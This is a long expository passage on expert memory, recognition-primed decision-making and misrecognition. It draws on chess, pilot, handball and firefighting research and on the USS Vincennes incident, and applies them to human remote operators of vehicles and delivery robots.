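An experiment by Alberti, Shahar and Crundall (2014), which Robbins and Chapman describe, suggests that experienced drivers lose more than novices when their field of view is narrowed. Twenty novices and twenty experienced drivers drove a simulator with either a narrow or a wide view. Only the experienced drivers used the outer parts of the wide view when identifying a hazard. Novices hardly looked there, so they lost little when the view was narrow. The experiment did not test remote drivers, so the size of the loss in a control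 room is unknown.

The pooled studies only partly support this. Experienced drivers had a significantly wider horizontal spread of gaze in studies where people controlled a vehicle and the view filled at least 90 degrees, but not in studies where they watched a smaller screen. The two sets of studies did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28), and people watching the smaller screens also had no driving to do, so these results do not show that a small screen removes the difference.

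A wide-angle camera brings the side roads back into view but compresses the scene. If a monitor fills 40 degrees of the operator's view and shows 120 degrees of street, everything appears at about a third of its natural width. A cyclist who would have been 45 degrees to the left now appears 15 degrees from the centre, so the operator can look at her sooner but will find her harder to recognise. The compression also narrows the operator's spread of search in degrees, whatever their skill, so that spread can't be meaningfully compared with a driver's on the road.

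## How memory lets experts understand a scene quickly

People can hold only a few things in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven in 1956, and in some later models the limit is only three. A busy street contains more than that, even before an operator works out what any of it means. Most of the evidence suggests that experts have ordinary working memory limits but cope better because each thing they hold in mind carries more information.

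### Chunks on a chessboard

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered no more moves than weaker players, but could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated his test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds, then set out the pieces they remembered on an empty one. The middle-game positions, taken from real games, had 24 to 26 pieces. The master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

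When the researchers placed the chess pieces at random, all three players recalled them less well than the beginner had recalled real positions, and the master lost his advantage. His advantage therefore did not come from a larger memory, which would have helped him with both kinds of board.

Chase and Simon proposed that strong chess players remember chunks, familiar groups of items stored as single units. A master can remember a king behind a row of pawns as one chunk. Working memory holds only a label for the chunk, and the label gives access to the details in long-term memory. In the same way, someone remembering the word "pavement" doesn't have to remember its eight letters separately.

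Chase and Simon timed the pauses between a player's placements of chess pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other, while pieces separated by longer pauses were related little more often than expected by chance.

| | Master | Amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly | 16 | 8 | 4 |
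| Pieces in the first chunk recalled | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Number of chunks recalled | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Seconds between pieces when copying, with a look back | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The master's first chunks were larger, as expected. He also recalled more chunks, contrary to what Chase and Simon expected if everyone's working memory was about the same size. Among other explanations, they suggested that he sometimes worked out where pieces ought to be instead of remembering them. De Groot had pointed out that a person could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting out a typical master position. A recall score therefore mixes what people saw with what they could infer, which makes memory tests harder to interpret. A person taking over a vehicle can use both what they see and what they infer.

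The last row of the table comes from a separate task, in which the players copied a position that stayed in view. The master took in no more pieces per glance than the beginner but needed less time for each one. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that chunks make perception faster, though it comes from only one master.

*Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed later experiments with more players and found that strong players generally keep a small advantage even on randomly arranged boards. Someone who knows thousands of patterns will recognise a few that occur by chance. Masters still place only about 5.5 of 25 randomly arranged pieces correctly, according to *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* (Gobet, 2000).

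### Keeping a scene within reach

When Neil Charness gave chess players another task between seeing a position and recalling it, their recall was only slightly worse. This was hard to explain with the original chunking theory, in which people need about eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory. After a five-second look, most of a chess position should therefore still be in short-term memory, where another task would displace it.

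In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts use long-term working memory, a skilled way of storing current information in long-term memory so that cues held in mind can retrieve it quickly. Gobet describes the theory in detail before criticising it.

An expert encodes new information by connecting it to patterns and schemas already in long-term memory. A schema is an organised memory of a kind of situation, including its usual parts and causes and how it usually unfolds. The expert also links the information to retrieval cues, which practice has organised into a stable structure. Only the cues have to stay in short-term memory, and the expert uses them to retrieve details when needed. After an interruption, once the expert recovers the cue, they can retrieve the rest without studying the scene again.

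The best evidence comes from two people, SF and DD, who trained themselves to remember long strings of digits. They turned groups of digits into things they already knew, such as ages or running times, so that 3, 5, 8 might become a mile run in 3 minutes 58 seconds. They then stored each group at a known place in a hierarchy. Such a hierarchy takes extensive practice to build and typically works for only one kind of material, so learning to store digits this way helps little with remembering letters.

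Most people use an ordinary version of this skill when they read. Hambrick (1998), summarizing the theory, notes that readers need access to what they read earlier to understand the next part of a text. A reader who puts down a novel to answer the phone can usually carry on from the same sentence.

On this account, a driver who was following the traffic and looked down for five seconds can recall the earlier scene and look for what has moved. A remote assistant who is new to the street can draw only on knowledge of similar streets.

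### One bus, two operators

Schemas also help people decide what matters. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* points out that cockpit information is not always marked as relevant. Its relevance may depend on the whole flight situation, so pilots can pick out relevant information only if they can recall the knowledge that gives it meaning. A schema can therefore affect all three levels of situation awareness, including perception.

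Suppose a remote operator takes over a car on a two-way street. A bus has stopped ahead on the left with its doors open. Two passengers have got off, and one is pushing a pram towards the front of the bus. A flashing beacon visible over the bus's roof marks a zebra crossing just beyond, but the bus hides most of the crossing. A car in the opposite lane is braking. A cyclist is waiting behind the bus.

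The table illustrates the theory by showing what a hypothetical novice and expert might do with this scene.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Must store | Bus on the left; doors open; two passengers; pram moving forward; beacon; oncoming car braking; cyclist | "Bus unloading at a crossing"; pram moving forward; cyclist |
| Can infer from the schema | Little beyond "the bus is in the way" | People may come out from in front of the bus; the oncoming driver may be braking for someone already on the crossing; the bus will move off soon after its doors close |
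| Still has to check | Everything, in no particular order | The front corner of the bus, then the cyclist |

The novice has seven things to remember, which is about the limit, and hasn't yet connected the beacon with the braking car. The expert has three, and the first is a label that brings back the open doors, the passengers and the crossing, because these are usual parts of the situation. The expert only needs to store separate details that the schema leaves open, such as which way the pram is going.

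The schema also fills in what neither operator can see. The braking car suggests that its driver can see the hidden side of the crossing. An expert who knows this will treat the crossing as occupied until it proves to be empty, while a novice may see the slowing car as a chance to pull out round the bus.

If another vehicle now needs help for ten seconds, the expert should be able to remember "bus unloading at a crossing" and recall the rest from that. The novice may have forgotten several of the seven items and has no label to help recall them. The schema can mislead the expert if the bus has in fact broken down, because the expectations that come with it will not apply.

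### Memory capacity or retrieval skill in pilots

If this account is right, general memory capacity should matter less as people gain skill in a particular job. The psychologists Young Woo Sohn and Stephanie Doane tested this by comparing 25 student pilots, who had flown 60 hours on average, with 25 instructors, who averaged about 900.

The researchers measured general capacity by having pilots decide whether each letter was a mirror image while remembering either the letters or the directions they were tilted. To measure retrieval skill, they showed each pilot two pictures of an instrument panel for 40 seconds, then had the pilot count backwards in threes for 30 seconds to clear short-term memory. The pilot then filled in the readings from one of the panels. Some panels showed ordinary flight and others showed impossible combinations of readings. The retrieval score was the difference in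 recall between these two kinds of panel.

The instructors recalled 65% of the readings from ordinary panels and the students 56%. With impossible panels, the figures were 37% and 35%, so the instructors did not have significantly greater general memory capacity. This pattern resembles the chess result, but the gap between the groups is smaller.

In the situation awareness task, pilots saw a target height, heading and speed, then two panels showing the aircraft about five seconds apart. They had to judge whether the aircraft would reach the target in the next five seconds, which requires projection. Instructors judged more accurately than students but answered no faster. Because every pilot had a fixed 20 seconds to study the first panel, differences in how quickly they understood it could have gone undetected. The accuracy result shows that experts understood more in the time available,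 which is only indirect evidence about speed.

Retrieval skill accounted for 15% of the variation in pilots' accuracy, general capacity for another 9%, and the interaction between the two for a further 7%. As the theory predicts, capacity made a clear difference among pilots with low retrieval skill but little difference among those with high skill.

Within the separate groups, capacity predicted the students' performance and retrieval skill predicted the instructors'. This result is less secure than the interaction because the researchers found no significant difference when they directly compared these relationships between students and instructors.

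Two further studies from the same research programme found a similar pattern. Sohn and Doane reported in *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* (2004) that spatial memory capacity best predicted novices' situation awareness, while spatial retrieval skill best predicted experts'. In *New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities* (2003), Doane described a study for the US Navy that included 52 of its student and instructor pilots. Capacity predicted how often novices chose the wrong controls, and retrieval skill predicted how well experts judged the aircraft's situation. Because these outcomes differ, the comparison does not show that one ability replaces the other in the same task.

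Doane also concluded that capacity and retrieval skill are separate abilities because their scores were not correlated. The earlier study of 50 pilots found the same, but its correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.45, so the two abilities could be unrelated or moderately related.

The instructors' higher retrieval scores may reflect better inference as well as better storage, as with the chess master who placed pieces where they ought to be. On an ordinary panel, a pilot who remembers that the nose was up and the power high can work out that the aircraft was probably climbing, but the same reasoning gives the wrong answer on an impossible panel.

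The way researchers measure situation awareness probably also affects how important memory capacity appears. *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise*, a study of 36 pilots, used both offline measures (the kind that includes SAGAT) and online ones (the kind that includes SPAM). Memory capacity and expertise explained 58% of the variation in offline scores. The useful predictors of online scores were expertise and the abilities to suppress an automatic response and divide attention. Since offline questions rely on memory, some of the apparent importance of capacity may come from the test. Online measures are closer to the situation of an operator whose video feed stays on.

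### Templates with slots

Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon kept the idea of chunks but revised the explanation of how experts use them. In their template theory, a chunk that a person sees many times grows into a template, which has a fixed core and slots for the parts that vary. In the bus example, the core might be a bus at a stop beside a crossing. The slots would hold who is getting off, which way they are walking and what is coming the other way.

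Because the slots already exist, a person can fill them quickly. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters describe a computer program based on the theory. The program takes a quarter of a second to put information into a slot, but two seconds to add it to an ordinary chunk. Its visual short-term memory can hold only three chunks or templates, but a chess template typically stores about ten pieces, so three templates are enough for most of a board.

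Templates and long-term working memory both explain how experts store new information quickly. Gobet argues that Ericsson and Kintsch's account of long-term working memory is too vague to test, because they do not define patterns or schemas or give the time needed to encode a cue. They also describe a retrieval structure as stable, but in discussing reading they use the term for something a reader builds in seconds.

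Ericsson and Kintsch suggested that chess masters have a retrieval structure corresponding to the 64 squares of the board. Gobet's strongest argument against this is that masters remember random positions too poorly. If they could store each piece on its square, they should recall these positions well when given enough time, but after a full minute they recall no more than 70% of the pieces. A defender could reply that masters store familiar patterns instead of single pieces, which would explain the poor result. Gobet answers that the patterns would then be enough to explain masters' memory without the 64-square structure.

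Gobet helped to develop the rival theory, so readers may want to discount some of his criticism. He accepts that there is good evidence for retrieval structures in SF and DD, and that experts store information in long-term memory faster than the original chunking theory allowed. He objects to extending an account of deliberate memory training to every kind of expert. This objection also applies to drivers and robot operators, who don't usually set out to memorise streets. Delaney (2018) later found shortcomings in both theories, and called for predictions from long-term working memory theory that are precise enough to compare with those of template theory.

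### Constraints in the task

Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang based their explanation of expert memory on the task rather than the mind. Under their 1998 constraint attunement hypothesis, experts remember more than novices when a scene contains relationships relevant to the goal and the experts attend to them. The more of these relationships there are, the larger the experts' advantage can be. In the bus scene, for example, passengers get off on the pavement side and traffic must give way at the crossing. If nothing in a scene constrains anything else, experts should do no better than novices.

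The constraint attunement hypothesis predicts where experts can have an advantage but does not describe the mental steps that produce it. Simon and Gobet, in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, objected that the hypothesis was not new and that the dispute was partly about whether psychology should explain performance or process. Vicente (2000) replied to them and to Ericsson's group in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*. The two approaches are partly compatible because experts could use templates to exploit the constraints that Vicente and Wang describe.

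Vicente and Wang's hypothesis and template theory make different predictions about boards with no useful structure. Vicente and Wang noticed that ordinary random positions still contain a plausible set of pieces, because researchers make them by shuffling the pieces of a real game. A master could use the knowledge that each colour probably has one queen. They proposed randomising the choice of pieces as well, which can produce a board with three black knights and no white king. Their hypothesis predicts no advantage for experts on such a board, while template theory predicts a small one because a few familiar groups will still occur by chance.

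Gobet and Waters ran this test with 36 players, and the stronger players recalled more. This result is evidence against the claim that the advantage disappears completely, and it supports the explanation based on stored patterns. It barely weakens the more practical claim that experts benefit most from scenes with meaningful structure, which is also part of template theory.

### Tests that could separate the theories

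In a similar experiment with street scenes, researchers could show novice and experienced operators ordinary traffic, then the same objects in impossible places, then randomly chosen objects in random places. An expert advantage in the last condition would again favour stored patterns over constraints alone. To distinguish templates from long-term working memory, researchers would need to vary how long people see a scene and what they do afterwards. Template theory predicts that experts store a new detail quickly if it fits an existing slot and take much longer if it doesn't. Long-term working memory theory predicts good recovery after an interruption, but its supporters would have to specify beforehand how much an expert can store in, say, five seconds.

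The order in which information arrives could also help experts remember it. Ericsson and Kintsch cite the ability to store scrambled information as strong evidence for retrieval structures. But Gobet reports that chess players remember pieces better when they see them in familiar groups than in a random order. An operator who sees a street through several camera views, one after another, may also remember it less well if the views split up things that belong together.

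Several similar scenes test memory more than one interruption does. Chess players can remember more than one briefly shown board, but they recall less of each as the number of boards grows. One master practised this for 150 sessions with a memory technique and reached a plateau at about eight boards. An operator who supervises several robots also has to keep similar scenes apart, though the streets around the robots keep changing and the operator can look at them again.

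All these tests should include questions about what will happen next. In several medical studies, doctors with intermediate experience remembered more about a case than experts did, perhaps because the experts reached a conclusion sooner or remembered only what mattered. An expert operator might likewise forget a bus's colour and how many passengers it carried, but still know where the next pedestrian is likely to appear.

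## How recognition leads to a decision

An operator who has understood a street scene still has to decide what to do about it. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes traditional research on this step as assuming that a person surveys a known set of options, weighs the likely consequences of each and picks the best. Someone in a burning building has little time to do this. The recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people can choose an action without comparing options.

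Klein (2008) describes experience in this model as a repertoire of patterns. When the cues in a scene match a pattern, the person knows from it which other cues to look for, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do. These patterns are much like the schemas in the previous section, but they also include an action. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), published by Klein's company, stresses that the match is with a prototype built from many cases rather than one remembered case.

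The person then imagines carrying out the usual action. If it seems to work, they do it. If it nearly works, they adjust it, and if it fails, they imagine the next most typical one. They stop at the first action that is good enough, so they may never find out whether a better one existed.

### Three variants in one fire

The model has three variants. In a simple match, the person recognises both the situation and what to do about it. In diagnosis, the situation is unclear, so the person looks for an explanation that fits the cues. In action evaluation, the situation is clear but the person doubts whether the action will work, so they check it by mental simulation, imagining it step by step.

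*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a fire that shows all three. A captain arrived at a four-storey apartment block after a report of fire in the basement. He saw no smoke at the front, went down to the basement and found flames running up the laundry chute. This was a simple match. The usual response to a fire rising through a shaft is to attack it from above. He assumed the fire had only just started, and wanted a hose on the second floor. He did not consider evacuating the building.

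The pattern also led the captain to expect that his crews would get above the fire. Instead they reported that it had already passed the first floor, then the second, then the third. Back at the front of the building, he saw flames along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He now had to work out what kind of fire this was. He pictured it climbing the chute to the top floor, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the corridor to the front. Because of that explanation, he changed his goal from extinguishing the fire to getting people out, and he called for more crews.

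The front stairs were now the escape route and needed hoses to protect them, but his own crews' hoses were at the back. He realised that dragging hoses full of water round to the front would take longer than bringing in new crews with their own equipment. He assigned the new crews to the stairs, and they also helped to evacuate about twenty people. In the model, mental simulation means imagining an action like this in enough detail to find the problem with it.

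Klein and his colleagues at first described only the simple match and the evaluation of an action, and added diagnosis later. The labels here are therefore a later interpretation of the captain's account, and others are possible. For example, his last decision could equally be a comparison between moving the old hoses and waiting for new ones.

### What the fire officers said

The model came from interviews in 1985 with 26 fire officers, who each had at least 12 years' experience and averaged 23. According to ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," and said he just followed protocol.

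Each interview covered an incident that had tested the officer's command. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it, asking what the officer had known at each point, what the officer was trying to do, which other options the officer had considered, and how someone less experienced might have gone wrong. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, which the researchers defined as moments when the officer could have done something else.

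The researchers sorted these by how the officer had chosen. One enormous fire at an oil pumping station appears separately in the table.

| How the officer chose | Other incidents | Pumping station | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 117 | 10 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 | 18 (12%) |
| Constructed a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 (7%) |

The officers at the pumping station had never seen an incident like it. An oil tank had ruptured in midwinter, the site had no water, and the fire took a week to contain. Recognition accounted for 45% of decisions there, compared with 87% in the other incidents. The model predicts this lower share for people without the relevant experience. But these officers also had hours for some decisions and made many decisions in groups, and either could have led to more deliberation.

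The researchers had expected commanders under pressure to narrow the choice to two options and compare them, and considered even this a radical idea. They had also expected officers to reason from particular past fires, but found only three cases of an officer drawing on a specific earlier event. Because the results differed from these expectations, they can't be explained simply as the researchers finding what they had set out to find.

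The evidence still consists of officers' recollections, mostly of incidents less than a year old, though a few had happened more than five years earlier. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their own thinking. Klein and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking officers what they had seen, heard and thought at particular moments, instead of why they had acted. They also pressed for signs of deliberation before accepting any other account, but the officers insisted that they had not compared options, which makes it less likely that they were saying what the interviewers wanted to hear. An officer could still have considered and dismissed an alternative too quickly to notice or remember it.

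The coding is also weak because the team that proposed the model classified the decisions. Its members read and questioned each other's analyses but did not formally measure agreement between coders. The main result also depends on what they counted as a decision. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one, even one that only a foolish novice would consider, and then counted the moment as a decision point. Officers had identified more than one option at only 28 of the 156 points, and they compared options at 16 or 18 of those 28 (the report gives both figures). A critic who counts only those 28 as decisions could conclude that experienced commanders compare options more often than not.

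The interviews are better evidence for a more modest claim, that these officers seldom thought of alternatives. It is harder to establish that recognition was the reason, because the researchers used the category broadly. In one house fire, a captain's hose had no effect on the flames, and the room was strangely hot and quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues counted it as recognition because the cues had failed to match the usual pattern. If both a match and a mismatch count as recognition, it is hard to think of a quick expert decision that the category would exclude.

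Dekker and Hollnagel made the same complaint about situation awareness, and the answer is similar. The model has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The founding study also had no novices to compare with the experienced officers. Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes then studied both groups in simulated fires in *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*. Most of the tests discussed here, however, come from games, where it is easier to judge whether a decision was good.

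### First moves in chess

According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most critical claim is that people can use experience to produce a plausible option as the first one they consider. If experts' first ideas were usually poor, that would be strong evidence against the model.

In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked chess players to think aloud about positions. The first moves the players considered were much better than random legal moves. This fits the model, but random choice is a low standard, since most legal moves in a typical position are bad and any competent player will ignore them. A harder test is whether the first move is better than the moves the player thinks of next.

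In 2022, Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues studied how 34 chess players, some of them grandmasters, came up with moves and chose among them. The players often settled on the first move they thought of, and move quality declined from the first to the second and third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players of lower average strength. The players had 15 seconds to choose a move in each of four positions, then 45 seconds to list other candidates, and finally four minutes to calculate and decide.

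This time, the first move was not significantly better than the later ones (p = 0.159), and players kept it in only 37% of cases. The researchers suggest that first ideas become reliably better than later ones only at higher levels of skill. That could be true, but they did not find that level, and their other predictions were not all correct. For instance, they expected stronger players to list fewer moves, but they listed more.

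The four minutes of calculation seem to have improved the players' moves. Experts rated the moves 2.32 on average under time pressure and 2.93 without it, on a scale where the best move scored 5. Raab and colleagues nevertheless conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is difficult to reconcile with those averages. The improvement is consistent with the model's checking step, in which a person imagines what an action will lead to. It is just as consistent with players comparing several moves and picking the best, so it does not favour the model over the traditional account.

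### Chess with less time

If strong chess players choose moves mainly by recognition, having to move quickly should make their moves only slightly worse. In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall compared moves from speed games with moves from games at normal pace, and found that time pressure did little harm to the strongest players' moves. Gobet and Simon reached a similar conclusion in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*. They examined a top grandmaster's results when he played half a dozen other grandmasters at once. He had little time to look ahead in each game, but performed only slightly below his tournament rating.

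These results support recognition only if players have no time to calculate in fast games. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues that they do calculate in such games, and that better players calculate more accurately. If so, a master may play well at speed because of fast calculation rather than recognition.

A small loss of quality under time pressure may also have little to do with expertise. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports a study in which time pressure had essentially no effect on error rates unless players had less than 10 seconds for a move. Error rates depended far more on how many of the available moves were mistakes.

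Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that the difference in skill between players predicted the winner less well in faster games. If strong players relied more on fast processes than weak ones do, their advantage should have held or grown as the games got faster. Slow thinking therefore seems to matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Recognition probably gives a master a good place to start, but the master still has to look ahead.

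### First options in handball

Handball is more like driving than chess is, because the scene moves and the chance to act passes quickly. In *Take The First* (2003), Johnson and Raab showed handball players scenes from a game and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players gave their first idea immediately, listed others, then chose the one they thought best. Their first ideas tended to be better than their later ones, so players who listed many options had more chances to replace a good first choice with a worse one. In *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies* (2007), Raab and Johnson followed players of different skill levels for two years and recorded their eye movements. Again, the first option was often better than later ones.

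This result is good evidence for the claim that Klein considers most important, at least among trained players in a familiar sport, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model. In Johnson and Raab's explanation, the option most closely associated with the scene comes to mind first, and each later option fits less well. This requires neither a prototype that supplies goals and expectations nor mental simulation. To support the fuller model, an experiment would have to show that people who choose well have also formed the right expectation about what will happen next.

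*When to blink and when to think*, an experiment with 54 handball players, found that those who preferred intuition to deliberation chose faster and better. But the experiment did not assign players to a style, and the experts were also more intuitive, so the intuitive players may have chosen better because they were better at handball. The handball results therefore also do not show that people should go with their first idea instead of deliberating.

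Mental simulation has the least support from these experiments, and the best descriptions of it are still the officers' own stories. In one, a rescue lieutenant found a semi-conscious woman lying across the metal supports of a road sign above a motorway. He thought of a standard harness, imagined fitting it and realized that moving her into position would be dangerous. He rejected two ways of using a rescue strap, then settled on a ladder belt, which his crew could fasten from behind. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

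The belt was made for firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slid straight through it. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had carefully checked each action for the problems he could imagine, but he had not thought of the belt's size. The rescue shows that the procedure can work quickly, but can miss both a fault in the chosen action and a better alternative.

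### Recognising quickly and acting quickly

The officers estimated that they took less than a minute at 132 of the 156 decision points, though the researchers also counted answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates cover the time spent choosing an action but not the time spent understanding the situation, which they say was often the most important part of the decision. The founding study therefore does not show how quickly experienced officers gained situation awareness.

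The chess and handball experiments do not measure it either. Raab and colleagues gave players 15 seconds to take in a position and choose a move, so a good move does not show when the player understood the position. An experiment could separate understanding from choosing by stopping a scene at different moments, as Lu and colleagues did with their traffic clips, and asking some people what is about to happen and others what they would do. If experts answered the first question well before novices but took just as long as novices to answer the second, their advantage would lie in understanding the scene.

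An expert may also recognise a situation at once but have good reason to delay the usual action. At a chemical plant fire, one commander knew that foam was the standard way to put it out, but nearby storage tanks were hot enough that they might explode. He had his crews cool the tanks with water first, and watched the heat waves and steam coming off them to judge when it was safe to change to foam. A novice might have started with foam straight away, or used both together and diluted the foam. A delivery robot's operator who immediately recognises a van's reversing light may also keep the robot where it is until the van has gone. In the laundry chute fire, by contrast, the captain acted within moments of seeing the flames because he mistakenly assumed they had not yet spread far.

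## When a familiar appearance misleads an expert

The captain in the laundry chute fire corrected his mistake because his crews kept reporting that the fire was higher than he expected. Misrecognition, or mistaking a situation for a familiar kind, lasts longer when the contrary evidence is weaker.

Suppose a remote assistant receives a request from a car that has stopped behind a lorry. The lorry is outside some shops with its hazard lights flashing. Most lorries that look like this are making deliveries, but this driver has stopped to let a blind man cross. The obvious cues fit both cases, so they activate the assistant's schema for the more common one, and the assistant expects that the lorry will stay put and the car can go round it. The assistant then notices the brake lights are on, and supposes the driver has left a foot on the pedal. Someone moves in the cab, and the assistant supposes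 the driver is doing paperwork. The assistant changes their mind only when the man appears in front of the lorry, by which time the car is alongside it.

The assistant was right to expect a delivery at first. The mistake was to explain away each clue separately. In invented numbers, 95 of every 100 such lorries are delivering, so the odds of a delivery start at 19 to 1. Brake lights are on in 10% of deliveries and in 90% of the cases where a driver is giving way. Someone is in the driving seat in 20% of deliveries and always when the driver is giving way. If the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the odds after both are

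19 × (10 / 90) × (20 / 100) ≈ 0.42

and the chance of a delivery has fallen from 95% to about 30%. Either clue alone would have left a delivery the likelier explanation. An assistant who checks each clue against the original 95% and then forgets it will never change their mind.

### A good move that hides a better one

The best experimental evidence comes from chess and concerns a related error, in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After five puzzles that needed the same method, 64% of participants failed one that needed a simpler method, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five.

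In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave 34 strong chess players unlimited time to find the shortest win for White in a position with two solutions. One was smothered mate, a famous sequence in which White gives up the queen to trap the enemy king, which took five moves. The other was less familiar but took only three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the position again with one bishop moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked. A group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

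| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

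With the familiar win on the board, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, masters about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters about as well as Class C players. The familiar solution therefore lowered these experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a real game. The groups were small (the 50% for international masters is three of six players), but a second experiment with 36 other experts and four new positions gave a similar estimate.

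In the first experiment, every player noticed smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Grandmasters found it after a median of 7 seconds, while players who failed gave up after searching for 8 or 9 seconds, so the grandmasters did not succeed by searching longer. In the second experiment, stronger players more often saw the best move immediately, so it may have been more familiar to them. But even when they had not seen it immediately, international masters and grandmasters found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters. More expertise reduced the effect, but players who would count as experts in most studies were still misled.

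Experts also underestimated the effect. Twelve experts who had been shown both solutions to the first position predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none had found it.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded players' eye movements to find out why the search failed. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes stayed on the parts of the board relevant to the one they had already found. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) attributes this to an active schema, which directs attention to whatever is relevant to it, so people mostly find evidence that supports it. The effect also persisted after the smothered mate was removed. Players who had first seen the version with it took 78 seconds to find the short win that remained, while comparable players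 new to the problem took 37.

These experiments don't show that experts cling to ideas that fail, because missing a three-move win matters little to someone who has a five-move win. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions where the familiar move was either good but not the best, or a blunder. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move when it was good. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it, and the players' eyes gradually moved away from it. A chess player can discover a blunder by working out the opponent's replies, but the remote assistant cannot see behind the lorry and so may take longer to discover a mistake.

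A familiar warning sign can mislead people too. In another of the 2008 experiments, twelve chess players who specialised in one opening knew a standard plan and that a bishop on a certain square normally ruled it out. The researchers left the bishop there but moved a knight, among other changes, so that the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found this solution, but none of the other seven players did. Most of the players had thought of the plan but dismissed it. A familiar warning sign could similarly lead a remote assistant to keep a car waiting behind a lorry that really is making a delivery.

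### Knowing the rule but not using it

Bushfires tend to spread with the wind and uphill, so wind and slope have opposing effects when the wind blows downhill. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experts to predict how fires would spread. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope were opposed.

In the second experiment, the experts' predictions depended on what kind of fire they were told it was. When told that firefighters had to put the fire out, they expected it to follow the wind. When told that the same fire was a back burn, which firefighters light to use up the fuel in front of a larger fire, they correctly expected it to go uphill. Novices' predictions did not depend on the description in this way. The experts evidently knew that slope mattered, but did not apply this knowledge to a fire that had to be put out.

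Ordinary learners can also divide their knowledge like this. In *Knowledge Partitioning in Multiple Cue Probability Learning*, Little and Lewandowsky (2006) taught people to predict a category from how heavily a figure was shaded, while the figure's colour was irrelevant. Of the 19 people who learned the task accurately in the first experiment, nine formed two opposite rules about shading and used the colour to choose between them.

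A classroom test may show that an operator knows a rule, but not that the operator will use it. An assistant may remember that a stopped lorry can hide a pedestrian when a request mentions pedestrians, but not when the request mentions an obstacle.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used, was flying towards the ship, and did not answer the ship's radio warnings. This was consistent with an attack, but also with an airliner whose pilots did not realise the warnings were meant for them. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because they were already fighting Iranian gunboats and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American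 ship, the *Stark*, the year before.

The ship's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but members of the crew had reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that some of them had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. If so, this was a severe form of misrecognition, in which people misreported contrary evidence as well as explaining it away.

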